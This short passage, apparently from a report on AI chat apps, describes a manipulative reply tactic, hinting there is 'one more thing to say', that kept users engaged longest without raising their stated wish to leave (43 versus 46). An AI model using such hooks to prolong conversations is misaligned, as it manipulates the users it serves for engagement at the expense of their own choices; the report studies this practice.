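But commercial pressure alone would probably not remove the most effective tactic, which is hinting that there is one more thing to say. This hint kept people longer than any other reply, and participants were no more likely to say they would leave the app after reading it than after the plain reply (43 versus 46).
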